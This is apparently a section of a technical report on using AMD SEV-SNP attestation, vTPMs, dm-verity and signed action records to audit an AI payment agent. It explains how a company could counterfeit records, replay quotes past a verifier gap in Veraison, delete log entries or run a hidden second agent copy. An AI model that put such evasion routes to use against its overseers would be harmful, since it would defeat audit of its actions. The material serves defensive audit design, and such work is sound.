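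Eisoldt and colleagues wrote that an Azure guest could obtain only a report cached at boot, without custom data. Microsoft now documents a place in the vTPM for 64 bytes of user data. In a proposed change to snpguest, the developer hyperfinitism (2025) explained that a guest can get a fresh report by writing its 64 bytes there, after which the paravisor composes new claims and requests a report with their hash. Anyone verifying an Azure guest therefore needs the text of the claims as well as the report, and has to trust the paravisor to have composed the claims correctly.

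Eisoldt et al. and enclaive both write that AWS's reports are signed with a VLEK. According to AWS's current documentation, this applies only to shared hardware. Reports from Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer, are signed with a VCEK. Enclaive's finding that AWS hides CHIP_ID also cannot hold on Dedicated Hosts, because AWS's instructions for them use the chip's identifier to fetch its certificate.

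Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that customers of all three providers still have to trust the provider, and that this defeats the purpose of confidential computing. For the auditor in the payment case, the unmeasured disk is the bigger problem, because the company under suspicion controls it.

### Bringing the disk into the measurement

Measured direct boot extends the launch measurement to the kernel. Wilke and Scopelliti (2024), in *SNPGuard*, built an open-source tool for it, which works as follows:

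1. QEMU, the host program that launches the guest, hashes the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the kernel's command line.
2. QEMU writes the three hashes into a table inside the firmware.
3. The Secure Processor measures the firmware, including the table.
4. The guest starts, and the firmware hashes the kernel, ramdisk and command line that the host has given it. If any hash differs from the table, the firmware refuses to boot.

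To cover the rest of the disk, Wilke and Scopelliti use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a disk against a single hash. It divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes those hashes together in a tree until one root hash remains. Suppose a small disk has four blocks and the agent is in block 3. Writing H for the hash function and h1 to h4 for the hashes of the blocks:

left = H(h1 ‖ h2)

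right = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(left ‖ right)

Removing the rule about managers changes h3, which changes the right-hand hash and then the root. The company puts the root hash of the vetted disk on the kernel's command line, so the launch measurement depends on that hash too. While the machine runs, the kernel checks every block it reads and crashes if one doesn't match.

With both repairs in place, the company could try several ways to run the altered agent, even with an accomplice at the host:

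| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Attach the altered disk and keep the old command line | The kernel crashes when it reads the altered block |
| Attach the altered disk and put its root hash on the command line | MEASUREMENT changes |
| Write the vetted hashes into the firmware's table but supply a different kernel | The firmware refuses to boot |
| Load firmware that skips the comparison | MEASUREMENT changes |

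The host computes the hashes in step 1, but the auditor doesn't have to trust it, because a wrong hash either changes the measurement or stops the boot. The auditor does have to confirm that the ramdisk's startup script turns on dm-verity. The root hash covers only one disk, so if the agent reads its payment limit or its model's weights from somewhere else, the vetted code has to check those separately.

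A disk under dm-verity is read-only. SNPGuard copies the directories that programs need to write to, such as /tmp and /var, into the guest's encrypted memory. Their contents disappear at shutdown, so the agent has to send its log elsewhere. SNPGuard also creates new login keys at each boot so that the guest's owner can connect to the running machine. In the payment case the owner is the company under audit, so the examiner should approve only an image without such a login.

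SNPGuard can also encrypt the disk. The guest then starts only its kernel and ramdisk, and sends the owner a report with a fresh public key in REPORT_DATA. If the report is correct, the owner uses that key to send the disk's password securely. This keeps the disk's contents secret from the host, but the auditor learns little about the agent because the measurement covers only the kernel, ramdisk and command line. The company could encrypt an altered disk and supply its password in the same way, so the unencrypted version gives the auditor better evidence.

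Wilke and Scopelliti noted in 2024 that the large clouds did not fully support either version, since customers could not supply their own firmware. Some smaller hosts offer measured boot. VPSBG lets customers upload a single file containing the kernel, ramdisk and command line, and explains how to rebuild its firmware. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* describes a similar arrangement. VPSBG uses different firmware on SEV-SNP machines without measured boot, so the auditor must check which option the company chose.

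Azure has a partial equivalent for containers (packaged applications that share an operating system). According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the customer writes a policy listing the root hashes of the permitted container files, and HOST_DATA contains the policy's hash. Microsoft's software inside the guest enforces the policy. The altered agent would need a different policy, so its report would differ. But Microsoft's software was closed source, and the auditor would have to trust it to enforce the policy.

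### Recording later stages in a virtual TPM

Customers of the large clouds can also use a vTPM to record what the firmware starts. A TPM has a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the main boot registers, but it can extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(measured data))

Each stage of the boot measures the next one before starting it. For example, the firmware extends a register with the hash of the boot loader, and the boot loader does the same for the kernel. The vTPM then signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce, in a statement called a quote. The guest also supplies a log of the measurements, and the verifier recomputes the register values from the log to check that they match the signed ones.

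On Azure, the vTPM runs in the paravisor, and the hash in REPORT_DATA covers the public key that verifies its quotes. The auditor can therefore follow a chain from AMD's signature to the paravisor, then to the vTPM's key, and then to the measurements of the operating system. Google's vTPM has no such protection from the host. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* calls its SEV-SNP machines "hybrid" because AMD's hardware measures the launch, while a vTPM under the control of Google's hypervisor records the boot loader, the kernel and later software. Eisoldt and colleagues disregard that vTPM because they assume a hostile provider. An auditor who trusts Google and suspects only the company could reasonably use it.

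A verifier that checks the wrong registers can miss the altered agent even if the vTPM is trustworthy. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what each register records. PCR 7 holds the secure boot settings and stays the same for two different images signed under the same keys. Google recommends PCR 0 and PCR 7 for access rules because they rarely change, but for the same reason they are poor evidence of which agent is on the disk. PCR 8 includes the kernel's command line, so its value would change if a dm-verity root hash on that line changed. Without such a hash, the boot registers may be identical for the disks with the original and altered agents, since the boot loader reads the kernel but does not need to read the agent.

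The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can fill this gap. It hashes programs and other selected files as the system uses them and extends PCR 10 with the results. If IMA's rules cover the agent's program file, the log will contain a different hash for the altered agent.

### Compromise after launch

Suppose the company boots the vetted agent from a fully measured disk, and an attacker then sends an invoice that exploits a bug in the agent's document reader. The attacker takes over the running program and approves a payment. If the auditor then asks for a report with a new nonce, the Secure Processor will sign one with the same MEASUREMENT and REPORT_ID as before the attack, since both date from the launch.

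Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has four runtime measurement registers in addition to its launch measurement. On Google Cloud, three of them record the firmware's settings, the boot loader, and the kernel with its command line, and the fourth is free for the customer's software. These registers work like PCRs, but Intel's hardware-protected TDX module keeps them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) confirms that SEV-SNP has no runtime measurement registers.

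TDX might not catch the malicious invoice either. A runtime register changes only when software in the guest measures something and extends the register with the result. If the vetted agent were written to record each configuration file it loads, a new payment limit in one of those files would change the register's value. But an attacker who takes over the program in memory need not load a file, so nothing would extend the register.

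### A vTPM that the host cannot reach

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) describes how SEV-SNP guests can similarly record software loaded after launch without trusting the cloud provider. A vTPM runs inside the Secure VM Service Module at privilege level 0, and the operating system runs at level 1. The operating system sends the vTPM commands through a page of encrypted memory. The hypervisor switches between the two levels but cannot read or change the commands.

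At each boot, the vTPM creates a new identity key from the processor's random numbers. It requests an attestation report with the digest of that key in REPORT_DATA and stores the report where a physical TPM would keep its manufacturer's certificate. If the report contains the expected MEASUREMENT and a VMPL of 0, the key belongs to the measured module, not to a fake vTPM in the operating system. The host could still launch the guest without the module, leaving the operating system at VMPL 0, and then only the measurement would reveal that the module was missing.

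Narayanan and colleagues ran each of four TPM commands 3,000 times and repeated the experiment three times. Their vTPM read the registers or signed a quote in about a fifth of the time taken by a vTPM that QEMU ran on the host for an ordinary virtual machine, and it extended a register in a little over half the time. A physical TPM took 0.26 seconds to sign a quote, about 25,000 times as long. The vTPM itself is therefore unlikely to slow the payment agent noticeably, though these figures don't include the time IMA takes to hash files.

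The design adds 1,500 lines of code to the service module, along with a small C library, the cryptographic library WolfSSL and Microsoft's reference TPM software. Narayanan and colleagues assume that WolfSSL and Microsoft's software have no bugs. They also rely on the processor to generate unpredictable random numbers, because anyone who could guess them could recreate the vTPM's keys. An earlier AMD bug had made the random-number instruction return a constant.

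If the attacker in the invoice example installs a new program, IMA can record its hash before it runs, and the attacker cannot later remove the hash from the vTPM. Narayanan and colleagues exclude attacks that exploit memory errors in a running program, because IMA measures only files. If the attack stays within the agent's memory, the quote will look normal.

### Evidence chosen by the verifier

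IMA can also slow down a busy machine. In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on guests compiling software. IMA added about 5% to the running time of a single Linux kernel build. With 64 builds at once, it increased the running time by as much as 62%, partly because it recorded file accesses across the whole system, including those unrelated to a given build.

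Galanou and colleagues instead let each verifier choose what the guest should record. Their system starts with measured direct boot and a dm-verity disk, so the launch measurement covers the system's own programs. An enforcer applies the verifiers' policies, a recorder collects evidence, and a reporter signs it. The system watches for events such as file access using eBPF, which lets small programs run at chosen points inside the Linux kernel. Other eBPF programs prevent every process except the enforcer from loading new eBPF programs or altering the logs.

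An auditor could ask this system for the hashes of the agent's files, the policy in force and the log entries about the agent. The guest would collect these, put their digest in REPORT_DATA, and return them with a hardware report. A changed payment limit would show up even if someone edited it long after launch, provided the policy covered the file containing the limit.

The prototype took 2.63 seconds at boot to check a disk of about 2.6 GB. A request for evidence on 12 small files took about 12 milliseconds, including about 5 to get the hardware report. An eBPF program that recorded which source code each build downloaded added negligible delay. Protected files opened slightly faster with the file guards on than off, which suggests that any slowdown from the guards was too small for the test to detect.

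Galanou and colleagues present their system as easier to adopt than a vTPM in the service module, which requires changes to the guest's software stack. However, their system needs measured direct boot, which the ordinary confidential VMs that Eisoldt and colleagues studied did not offer. It also adds the enforcer, recorder, reporter, a web server and all the eBPF programs to the code the examiner has to vet.

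These components run in or on top of the kernel they monitor. An attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel could switch off the recorder or use the reporter's key to sign false evidence. With a vTPM at level 0, the same attacker could withhold new measurements but could not reach the vTPM's keys or erase the measurements it already held.

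## Binding an agent's action record to a hardware report

A launch measurement identifies the software in a guest but doesn't cover the individual payment the auditor is asking about. In 2026 Anton Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, proposed a way to tie the record of a single action to the hardware's signature. Sokolov tested it twice, both times on an emulated TPM.

### The action evidence package

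Sokolov's record is an action evidence package (AEP), a signed account of what an automated system did, on whose authority and with what outcome. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, lists its contents. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and no working group there has adopted it. Its example happens to be a payment. A person approves a mandate that lets an agent pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a certain date, and the agent's recorder fills in these fields when it pays:

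| Field | Content in the payment case |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | A unique number for the payment |
| Authority | Digest of the mandate |
| Action | Digest of the payment instruction |
| Outcome | Digest of the bank's answer |
| Previous record (optional) | Digest of the record before this one |
| Platform evidence | Digest of the hardware evidence, or of a verdict on it |
| Audit context (optional) | A label for finding related records elsewhere |

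Each digest has to cover an exact string of bytes. If the agent hashes "48000" and the auditor's software hashes "48000.00", an unaltered record will fail the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a logging system for agents, avoids this with a binary format that allows only one encoding of each event. A digest can also reveal what a record contains, because anyone who can guess the supplier and the amount can hash the guess and compare. A record therefore needs to include random bytes if others will see its digest.

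Sokolov gives each package two verdicts. The authorization verdict comes from the package and the applicable policy, and is either authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate. The platform verdict comes from the hardware evidence, and is one of these:

- attested, if the evidence is valid and matches the reference values
- contested, if the evidence doesn't match them
- expired, if the evidence is out of date, or if a key or reference value behind it has lapsed

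The two verdicts can differ. If the agent reuses an action identifier to pay the same invoice again, the hardware evidence still passes because the machine hasn't changed, but the second payment is unauthorized. Sokolov is more interested in the reverse, an authorized action on a contested platform. In that case the log shows no problem, and only the hardware evidence shows that the company ran something other than the vetted agent.

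### The software-TPM experiment

For the first experiment, Sokolov ran swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM, on an ordinary workstation. A simulated boot extended PCRs 0 to 3, with a digest in PCR 3 standing in for the AI model. A script then hashed the outcome of a made-up package and combined the resulting hash with a fresh nonce in the quote's qualifying data, a field that the requester fills and the TPM signs, much like REPORT_DATA. A small program acted as the verifier and checked the signature, the qualifying data and the registers.

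| Case | What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good run | Nothing | Attested |
| Swapped model | Put a different digest in PCR 3 | Contested |
| Replayed quote | Checked the good run's quote against a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Presented a different outcome with the good run's quote | Rejected |

All four cases produced the intended results. The last two failed at the same check, because the nonce and the outcome both go into the qualifying data.

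The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not that it would withstand a dishonest operator, who could read the keys of an emulated TPM. It also didn't measure a real model file, and the made-up package was always authorized, so only the platform verdict varied.

According to the paper, the digest covered the package's outcome, but the later Internet-Draft describes it as covering the whole record. If the hardware signs only the outcome ("paid"), the company can add a manager's consent to the record afterwards and the quote will still match. Only the package's own signature would then reveal the change, and the company may hold the key for that signature. A payment agent should therefore hash the entire record.

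### The replay gap in Veraison

For the second experiment, in June 2026, Sokolov used a real verifier, a local copy of Project Veraison, which is open-source software for checking attestation evidence. The emulated TPM extended PCR 4 with the outcome's digest and signed a quote over PCRs 1 to 4, with Veraison's nonce in the qualifying data.

Veraison returned "affirming" for the good quote. It returned "contraindicated", its failing verdict, both when PCR 4 held a different outcome and when Sokolov flipped one byte of the signed data. Sokolov also rechecked the good quote's signature and registers without Veraison and found them correct.

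The swapped outcome was an easy catch, because Sokolov had given Veraison the correct register value for that one record beforehand. A real auditor cannot do this, since every payment produces a new value. Sokolov acknowledges this in the draft and describes a method for real use:

1. The verifier stores the approved register values from before any record.
2. The machine extends a register with the record's digest, logs the event and produces a quote.
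3. The verifier starts from the approved values, repeats the logged extension and compares the result with the quote.
4. It separately checks that the qualifying data matches the nonce and the record's digest.

Veraison never produced the "expired" verdict that the first experiment had given for a replayed quote. Sokolov found that this was because Veraison's scheme (the part that handles this type of TPM evidence) checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce. A company could therefore save a quote from a day when the vetted agent was running and submit it again after switching to another agent. Veraison also copied the current session's nonce into its result, which made it look as if the nonce had been checked.

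Sokolov reports that the original scheme accepts a replayed quote. According to the later draft, the run on the original scheme didn't include a replay, so the finding seems to be based on the code. The code is still good evidence, because it contains no comparison that could fail.

The fix has two parts:

1. One added line makes the scheme extract the nonce from the quote's signed data, so that a policy can read it.
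2. A short policy compares that nonce with the one Veraison issued for the session, and returns "contraindicated" if they differ.

Sokolov tested the repaired version by replaying a quote, which passed in its own session and failed in a new one. Sokolov reported the gap on 28 June 2026, and on 10 July a contributor proposed a change to Veraison that a maintainer approved. The change covers only the first part, so whoever runs the scheme still has to supply the comparison.

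Sokolov judged from the source code that Veraison's other TPM scheme had the same gap. The SEV-SNP scheme does not have this gap, because it compares REPORT_DATA with the nonce. An auditor who submits SEV-SNP reports to Veraison should therefore be safe from this replay, but one who submits vTPM quotes through the TPM schemes may not be.

Sokolov planned a run with a physical TPM for July 2026, but the draft's 31 August revision still reports only runs with emulated TPMs. There appears to be no published test of the package on SEV-SNP hardware.

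### The payment record in REPORT_DATA

SEV-SNP has room for the same binding. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, so a digest and a 32-byte nonce fill REPORT_DATA exactly. Suppose the agent pays a supplier 48,000 euros:

1. The bank accepts the instruction and includes a random 32-byte nonce, N, in its answer.
2. The agent writes the record R, which contains the invoice, the manager's consent, the amount, the bank's answer and N.
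3. The agent hashes R and requests a report with this value:

   REPORT_DATA = SHA-256(R) ‖ N

4. The agent stores R with the report and its certificates, and sends the bank a copy of the report.

Months later, the auditor hashes R and compares the result with the first half of the field. The auditor then gets N from the bank, compares it with the second half, and checks the rest of the report as usual.

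| What the company tries | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount in R | The first half no longer matches |
| Attaches an older report to a new record | Neither half matches |
| Writes a new digest into the stored report | AMD's signature fails |
| Produces the record and report with an altered agent | MEASUREMENT differs, if it covers the agent |
| Gets the vetted agent to record something false | Every check passes |

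The nonce shows that the report is new, but not that the record is, because an unchanged file always has the same digest. The agent therefore also writes N into R. The time the bank received its copy of the report is the latest the company could have created it. If a bank does not want this job, an independent timestamping service could do it.

If the bank requires a verdict before it pays, it must also prevent anyone from using the same verdict twice. Sokolov treats this as a separate check from the nonce, because an old record can still be a valid account of what happened without authorizing another payment.

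Any program with access to the guest's report device can choose REPORT_DATA, so the binding is useful only if the auditor pins a vetted image in which no program except the agent's recorder can request reports.

### Why citing a report is not enough

An AEP includes a digest of its hardware evidence, but the digest isn't enough to link the two, because anyone who has a copy of a report can cite it. The company could collect a genuine report from the vetted agent on Monday. On Friday, a clerk could type up a record of a payment that no manager approved, add the digest of Monday's report and sign the result with the company's key. The digest would match the report, even though the agent never saw the payment.

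One-way binding fails because the report was finished before the record existed, so it cannot contain the record's digest. When a report includes that digest, anyone who replaces the record needs a new report, and only software inside the guest can request one with a chosen REPORT_DATA. Sokolov therefore requires any design that claims to protect against replacement to include the outcome's digest in the data the hardware signs.

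A record and a report cannot each contain the other's digest, because each would have to be finished before the other. To bind them in both directions, the guest can get one report at startup, cite it in the record, and then get a second report that contains the record's digest. If both reports have the same REPORT_ID, they came from the same guest, and the company cannot pass the record off as the work of another machine. A nonce in both the record and the report, like N in the payment example, is a simpler link. It connects the record to one exchange with the bank but doesn't identify the guest in advance.

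### One report for a record, a batch or a key

Requesting a hardware report for every record takes time. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured about 4.4 milliseconds per report on an AMD EPYC 8124P server. When ten programs requested reports at once, the requests queued and the last one took about 44 milliseconds. A guest can therefore get at most about 227 reports a second, however many processors it has.

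A company with more traffic can batch its records and request one report per batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues batch an agent's events this way, using the same kind of hash tree that dm-verity uses for disk blocks.

Suppose a batch holds four payment records whose hashes are h1 to h4. To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the company gives the auditor the record, h4 and H(h1 ‖ h2). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the one in REPORT_DATA, without seeing the other three records. In a batch of 1,000 records, the proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

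Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain instead of putting them in a hardware report. Each root also includes the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In tests on simulated workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork of the log with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing a root for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. A payment agent could put the same root in a hardware report and on a blockchain. The report would identify the image that produced the batch, and the blockchain would keep a dated copy that the company could not change.

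The third option is to request one report for a key and let that key sign the records. The prototype of *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* does this on real SEV-SNP hardware. Its guest generates a signing key in memory and requests a report with:

REPORT_DATA = SHA-256(nonce) ‖ SHA-256(public key)

The key then signs the agreed configuration of the shared computation. In the payment case, it would sign each record. The auditor would check the hardware report once to confirm that the key came from the vetted image, and after that would only need to check ordinary signatures.

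The table compares the three for a company that makes 100,000 payments a day. It assumes batches of 1,000, a new key every hour, and reports that each take 4.4 milliseconds and 1,184 bytes.

| | One report per record | One report per batch | One report per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a day | 100,000 | 100 | 24 |
| Time spent on reports | 7 minutes 20 seconds | 0.44 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Storage for reports | 118 MB | 118 KB | 28 KB |
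| What the report's nonce dates | The binding of one record | The binding of the whole batch | The binding of the key, not of any record |
| What a thief can do with the agent's signing key | Nothing without a matching report | Nothing without a matching report | Sign any number of false records on any computer |

Binding the signing key to the report takes the least work, but it is the most dangerous option if the key is stolen. A thief could put last week's date on a record and sign it, and the old report would still authenticate the key. Replacing the key every hour helps only if the auditor can tell when a record was signed, which again requires a timestamp from outside the company. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* also points to a physical attack that can leak a private key while software in the guest is signing with it. This attack does not expose the key that signs the reports themselves,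 because AMD's Secure Processor does that signing separately.

The weakness of batching is that records must wait for a hardware report. At 100,000 payments a day, a batch of 1,000 takes about 14 minutes to fill, and an attacker who breaks into the guest during that time can rewrite every record that has no report yet.

For most payment agents, one report per record seems the best choice. Even at 100,000 payments a day, the reports take less than eight minutes of processing in total, and a key stolen from the guest is not enough to forge an entry. Batches make more sense for an agent that logs every file it opens, because it could produce more than 227 records a second.

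A guest with a vTPM in its service module could also extend a vTPM register with the hash of each agent action record. *PS-UIE* (2026), a system that controls which programs may run in a confidential virtual machine, does this for its own log, using PCR 16. It keeps the log at privilege level 0, where the operating system can pass it to the verifier but cannot rewrite it. The register cannot return to an earlier value while the machine runs, so a log with its last entries removed would no longer produce the value in a fresh quote. After the machine shuts down, the auditor can check the log only against saved quotes.

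### Whether the record is true

In June 2026, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the technology vendor OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute introduced TRACE, an open specification for hardware-backed records of what agents do. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that the Linux Foundation has since taken it over. TRACE builds on the same RATS architecture as Sokolov's package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* called it a "tamper-proof receipt". That comparison is too generous, because a receipt normally comes from the party that was paid, but this kind of record is written by the payer's own software.

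The hardware signs a digest without checking whether the record it represents is true. If the agent misreads the bank's answer and records a rejected payment as accepted, the report will bind that false entry as firmly as a correct one. The log also cannot establish what happened after an attacker took over the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise to protect only the entries written before a break-in, and do not claim that later ones are true.

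*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an accurate log supports a false claim. A firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. But company policy requires approval through a separate authorization server, which has no record of one. The claim is false, although nobody tampered with the agent's log. If the agent had run in a confidential virtual machine, a hardware report would have bound the same entry without helping the auditor detect the missing approval.

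The auditor should likewise check the manager's consent in the payment record against the system where the manager gave it, and should ask the bank whether the money moved. Hardware evidence helps by connecting these records to a particular program, but it cannot replace either of them.

### Records that never reach the auditor

The company can also withhold records. Suppose the agent made 500 payments and the company deletes the last 20 entries before the auditor arrives. The remaining 480 still form an unbroken chain, and each has a valid report. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes screening software for AI agents that design genomes, explains that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". The shortened log therefore looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after 480 payments.

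To detect that recent entries were deleted, the auditor needs the latest digest and the number of entries from someone outside the company. If the bank received a note yesterday that the log had 500 entries, a log with 480 entries today is incomplete. A note protects only the entries made before it, so if the agent sends one after every 100 payments, the company can still delete up to 99 recent entries without contradicting the last note.

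Publishing digests doesn't force the company to produce the records behind them, either. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a blockchain preserves the root of a batch but not its contents, so somebody also has to keep a copy of the records. If a batch is missing, the auditor can at least tell from the root that something once existed.

A second copy of the agent is harder to notice. The company could start the vetted image on two machines, run ordinary payments through one and suspicious payments through the other, and show the auditor only the first log. That log would be complete, with no gaps in its numbering. The two machines would have different REPORT_IDs, but the auditor would never see a report from the second. The company could also make the suspicious payments by hand, without using the agent or creating any record.

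Zhao therefore requires a comparison with a record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear. For payments, the obvious choice is the bank statement. Every payment on the statement should match an entry in the log, and vice versa. A payment without an entry proves that the log is incomplete. If the statement for one month is missing, the auditor should call the company's claim undecidable for that month, even if every surviving record passes.

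Signed receipts from the bank could serve the same purpose if they were kept in a public log, as in Figuera's design, but the log's operator can withhold a receipt, and the agent's owner would see nothing wrong with the receipts that did arrive. A bank could also sign an old event again and make one payment look like two. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real purchase might leave one with the bank, one with the supplier and one with the shipping company. Even then, the auditor can check only known accounts and services, and a payment from an undisclosed account would appear in none of them.

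## Pinning a vetted image: attested builds with Kettle

Putting a payment record's digest in REPORT_DATA ties the record to a launch measurement, but the measurement only identifies an image. Asad and colleagues describe it as "identity, not behavior". The Secure Processor measures an image with a backdoor in the same way as a sound one, and the report doesn't reveal the backdoor. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, traces this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. An auditor who wants to know how a payment came about therefore has to pin the image by getting a reference value from someone who has examined the agent and rejecting every report with a different measurement.

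### Binding without pinning

Suppose a clerk paid a supplier 48,000 euros by hand, without a manager's consent. The company now wants a record in which the vetted agent made the payment and a manager approved it. How it can counterfeit one depends on what the auditor checks:

| | Auditor accepts any image | Auditor pins the vetted image |
|---|---|---|
| Record not bound to the report | Type a record and attach any genuine report | Run the vetted agent once, then attach its report to a typed record |
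| Record bound to the report | Type a record in another confidential VM and request a report on it there | Get the false record out of the vetted image itself |

Pinning without binding achieves little, because one genuine report from the vetted agent will go with any number of typed records. Binding without pinning looks much stronger, since AMD's hardware has signed a digest of this exact record. But anyone can rent an SEV-SNP machine and do the following:

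1. The company starts a confidential VM with an ordinary copy of Linux.
2. The clerk logs in and types the record R, with the invented consent and the bank's nonce N.
3. The clerk requests a report with REPORT_DATA = SHA-256(R) ‖ N.
4. The company gives the auditor R, the report and AMD's certificates.

The signature is genuine, both halves of REPORT_DATA are correct, and the firmware may be up to date. Neither the nonce nor the bank statement helps detect the forgery, because the bank sends the nonce to whoever makes the payment, and the payment really happened. Only MEASUREMENT can reveal the forgery, and on the large clouds even that may match, since it doesn't cover the disk.

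### What a vetted image must refuse

If the auditor requires both binding and pinning, the company has to produce its false record from inside the vetted image. This is easy if the image accepts logins. The clerk can log in after launch, type the record there and request a report, and MEASUREMENT will still match.

Someone who reads only the agent's code may not notice the login. Many cloud images run cloud-init, a program that configures a machine after it boots and can install software and login credentials. Galanou and colleagues point out that these changes don't appear in the attestation report. Their system takes its initial settings, including login keys, from the measured kernel command line, so adding a login changes the measurement.

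The company may not even need a login. Some images offer a network service that returns a report containing whatever 64 bytes the caller sends, so that verifiers can submit a nonce. The company could compute SHA-256(R) ‖ N for its false record and submit the result as a nonce. To prevent this, the image can hash everything it receives together with a fixed label:

for a record: REPORT_DATA = SHA-256("record" ‖ R) ‖ N

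for a nonce: REPORT_DATA = SHA-256("nonce" ‖ nonce) ‖ zeros

A caller would then have to break SHA-256 to find a nonce that produces the value for a record.

An examiner who vets an image for this purpose should confirm that it refuses all of these:

| The image must refuse | What the company could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Logins, remote consoles and debugging shells | Type a false record inside the protected machine |
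| Code and settings that arrive after launch without a check against a measured hash | Replace the agent or raise its payment limit |
| Report requests from any program except the recorder | Get AMD's signature on a digest of its choice |
| Finished records from outside | Have the recorder hash a record that the agent never produced |
| Requests to export the agent's signing keys | Sign records on another computer |
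| Firmware settings stored outside the measured image | Change how the machine boots |

The last row comes from a discussion among QEMU developers about an earlier generation of SEV. Berrangé asked for the documentation to warn that measuring a guest is not secure if its firmware keeps settings in separate storage.

An examiner needs the source code to check this list. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* argues that outsiders without it cannot rule out a hidden path from the host into the guest. Chutes sells such a service and has a commercial reason to favor openness, but the argument is sound.

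These refusals make the agent harder to run because the company's engineers cannot log in to fix a crash or inspect a strange decision. Even a small repair needs a new image, another examination and a new pin.

### Computing the expected measurement

The examiner reads source code, while the report contains a hash. Connecting them requires building the image files from the source and then computing the launch measurement from those files.

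The documentation for virtee's free tool *sev-snp-measure* gives an example of the second step. The user supplies a firmware file, a kernel, an initial ramdisk, a kernel command line, the number of virtual processors (one) and their type (EPYC-v4). The tool hashes the firmware, adds the kernel, ramdisk and command line, and then adds the starting state of each virtual processor. The result is a value beginning 1c8bf2f3.

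Two of the inputs can change the measurement even if nobody changes the agent. QEMU writes the processor type into one of the guest's starting registers, so the same files have a different measurement on another type of virtual processor. The starting state also includes a number in which each bit switches on one hardware feature. Before Linux 6.6, its default was 1, with only bit 0, for SEV-SNP itself, switched on. Later kernels also switch on bit 5, for DebugSwap, by default, which makes the number 1 + 32 = 33, or 0x21. Upgrading the host's kernel can therefore make an unchanged agent fail the auditor's check.

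The hosting provider Verda publishes a script that reads the measurement from a report, runs sev-snp-measure and compares the two values. An auditor who uses such a script should get the image files from the examiner, not from the company.

### Why rebuilding often gives a different hash

The other step, from source to files, is harder. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same bytes. With a reproducible build, the examiner can read the source, build the image and publish its measurement, and anyone who doubts the value can repeat the build.

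Ordinary builds of the same source code differ for trivial reasons, and even a harmless difference changes the measurement. A compiler may insert the date or the name of the build folder into the program. File systems can list the same files in a different order, and archive tools record each file's modification time. Dependencies, the outside packages that a program uses, cause more trouble because if the build instructions specify the newest version of a package, next month's build may contain different code.

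*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tested how often outsiders can rebuild TEE software and get the published measurement. It examined 115 deployments, most of them for Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Technology | Deployments | With both source and a reference to compare | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
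| Intel SGX | 95 | 22 | 6 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Intel TDX | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unspecified | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 115 | 27 | 10 |

91% of the deployments were not reproducible, and three of the ten successes needed unpublished information from the developers. One of these, Microsoft's CCF framework, matched only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Gramine's documentation listed Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the official release was built on Debian 11 with particular compiler settings. Two other products created a new security certificate during every build and included it in the measured program, so no two builds could match.

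Wilde and colleagues reproduced all four SEV-SNP projects that had published both source and a reference, without help from the developers. They could not attempt the other eleven because the source, the reference or both were missing. The sample is small, but it casts doubt on one developer's claim to the researchers that the amount of software in a confidential VM makes reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee".

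Among non-academic projects, 43% of those that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto were reproducible, compared with 5% of those with no identifiable build system. These tools make developers pin dependencies by naming each one by its exact hash. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, recommend listing the exact packages in a lockfile and building in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) relies on these practices so that two machines can compute each other's reference values without a trusted third party.

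The effort seems reasonable for a program that approves payments. One developer in the interviews had assigned an employee to the problem for five or six weeks. Another estimated that it had taken perhaps 5% to 10% of development work over the years.

### Signing the build instead of repeating it

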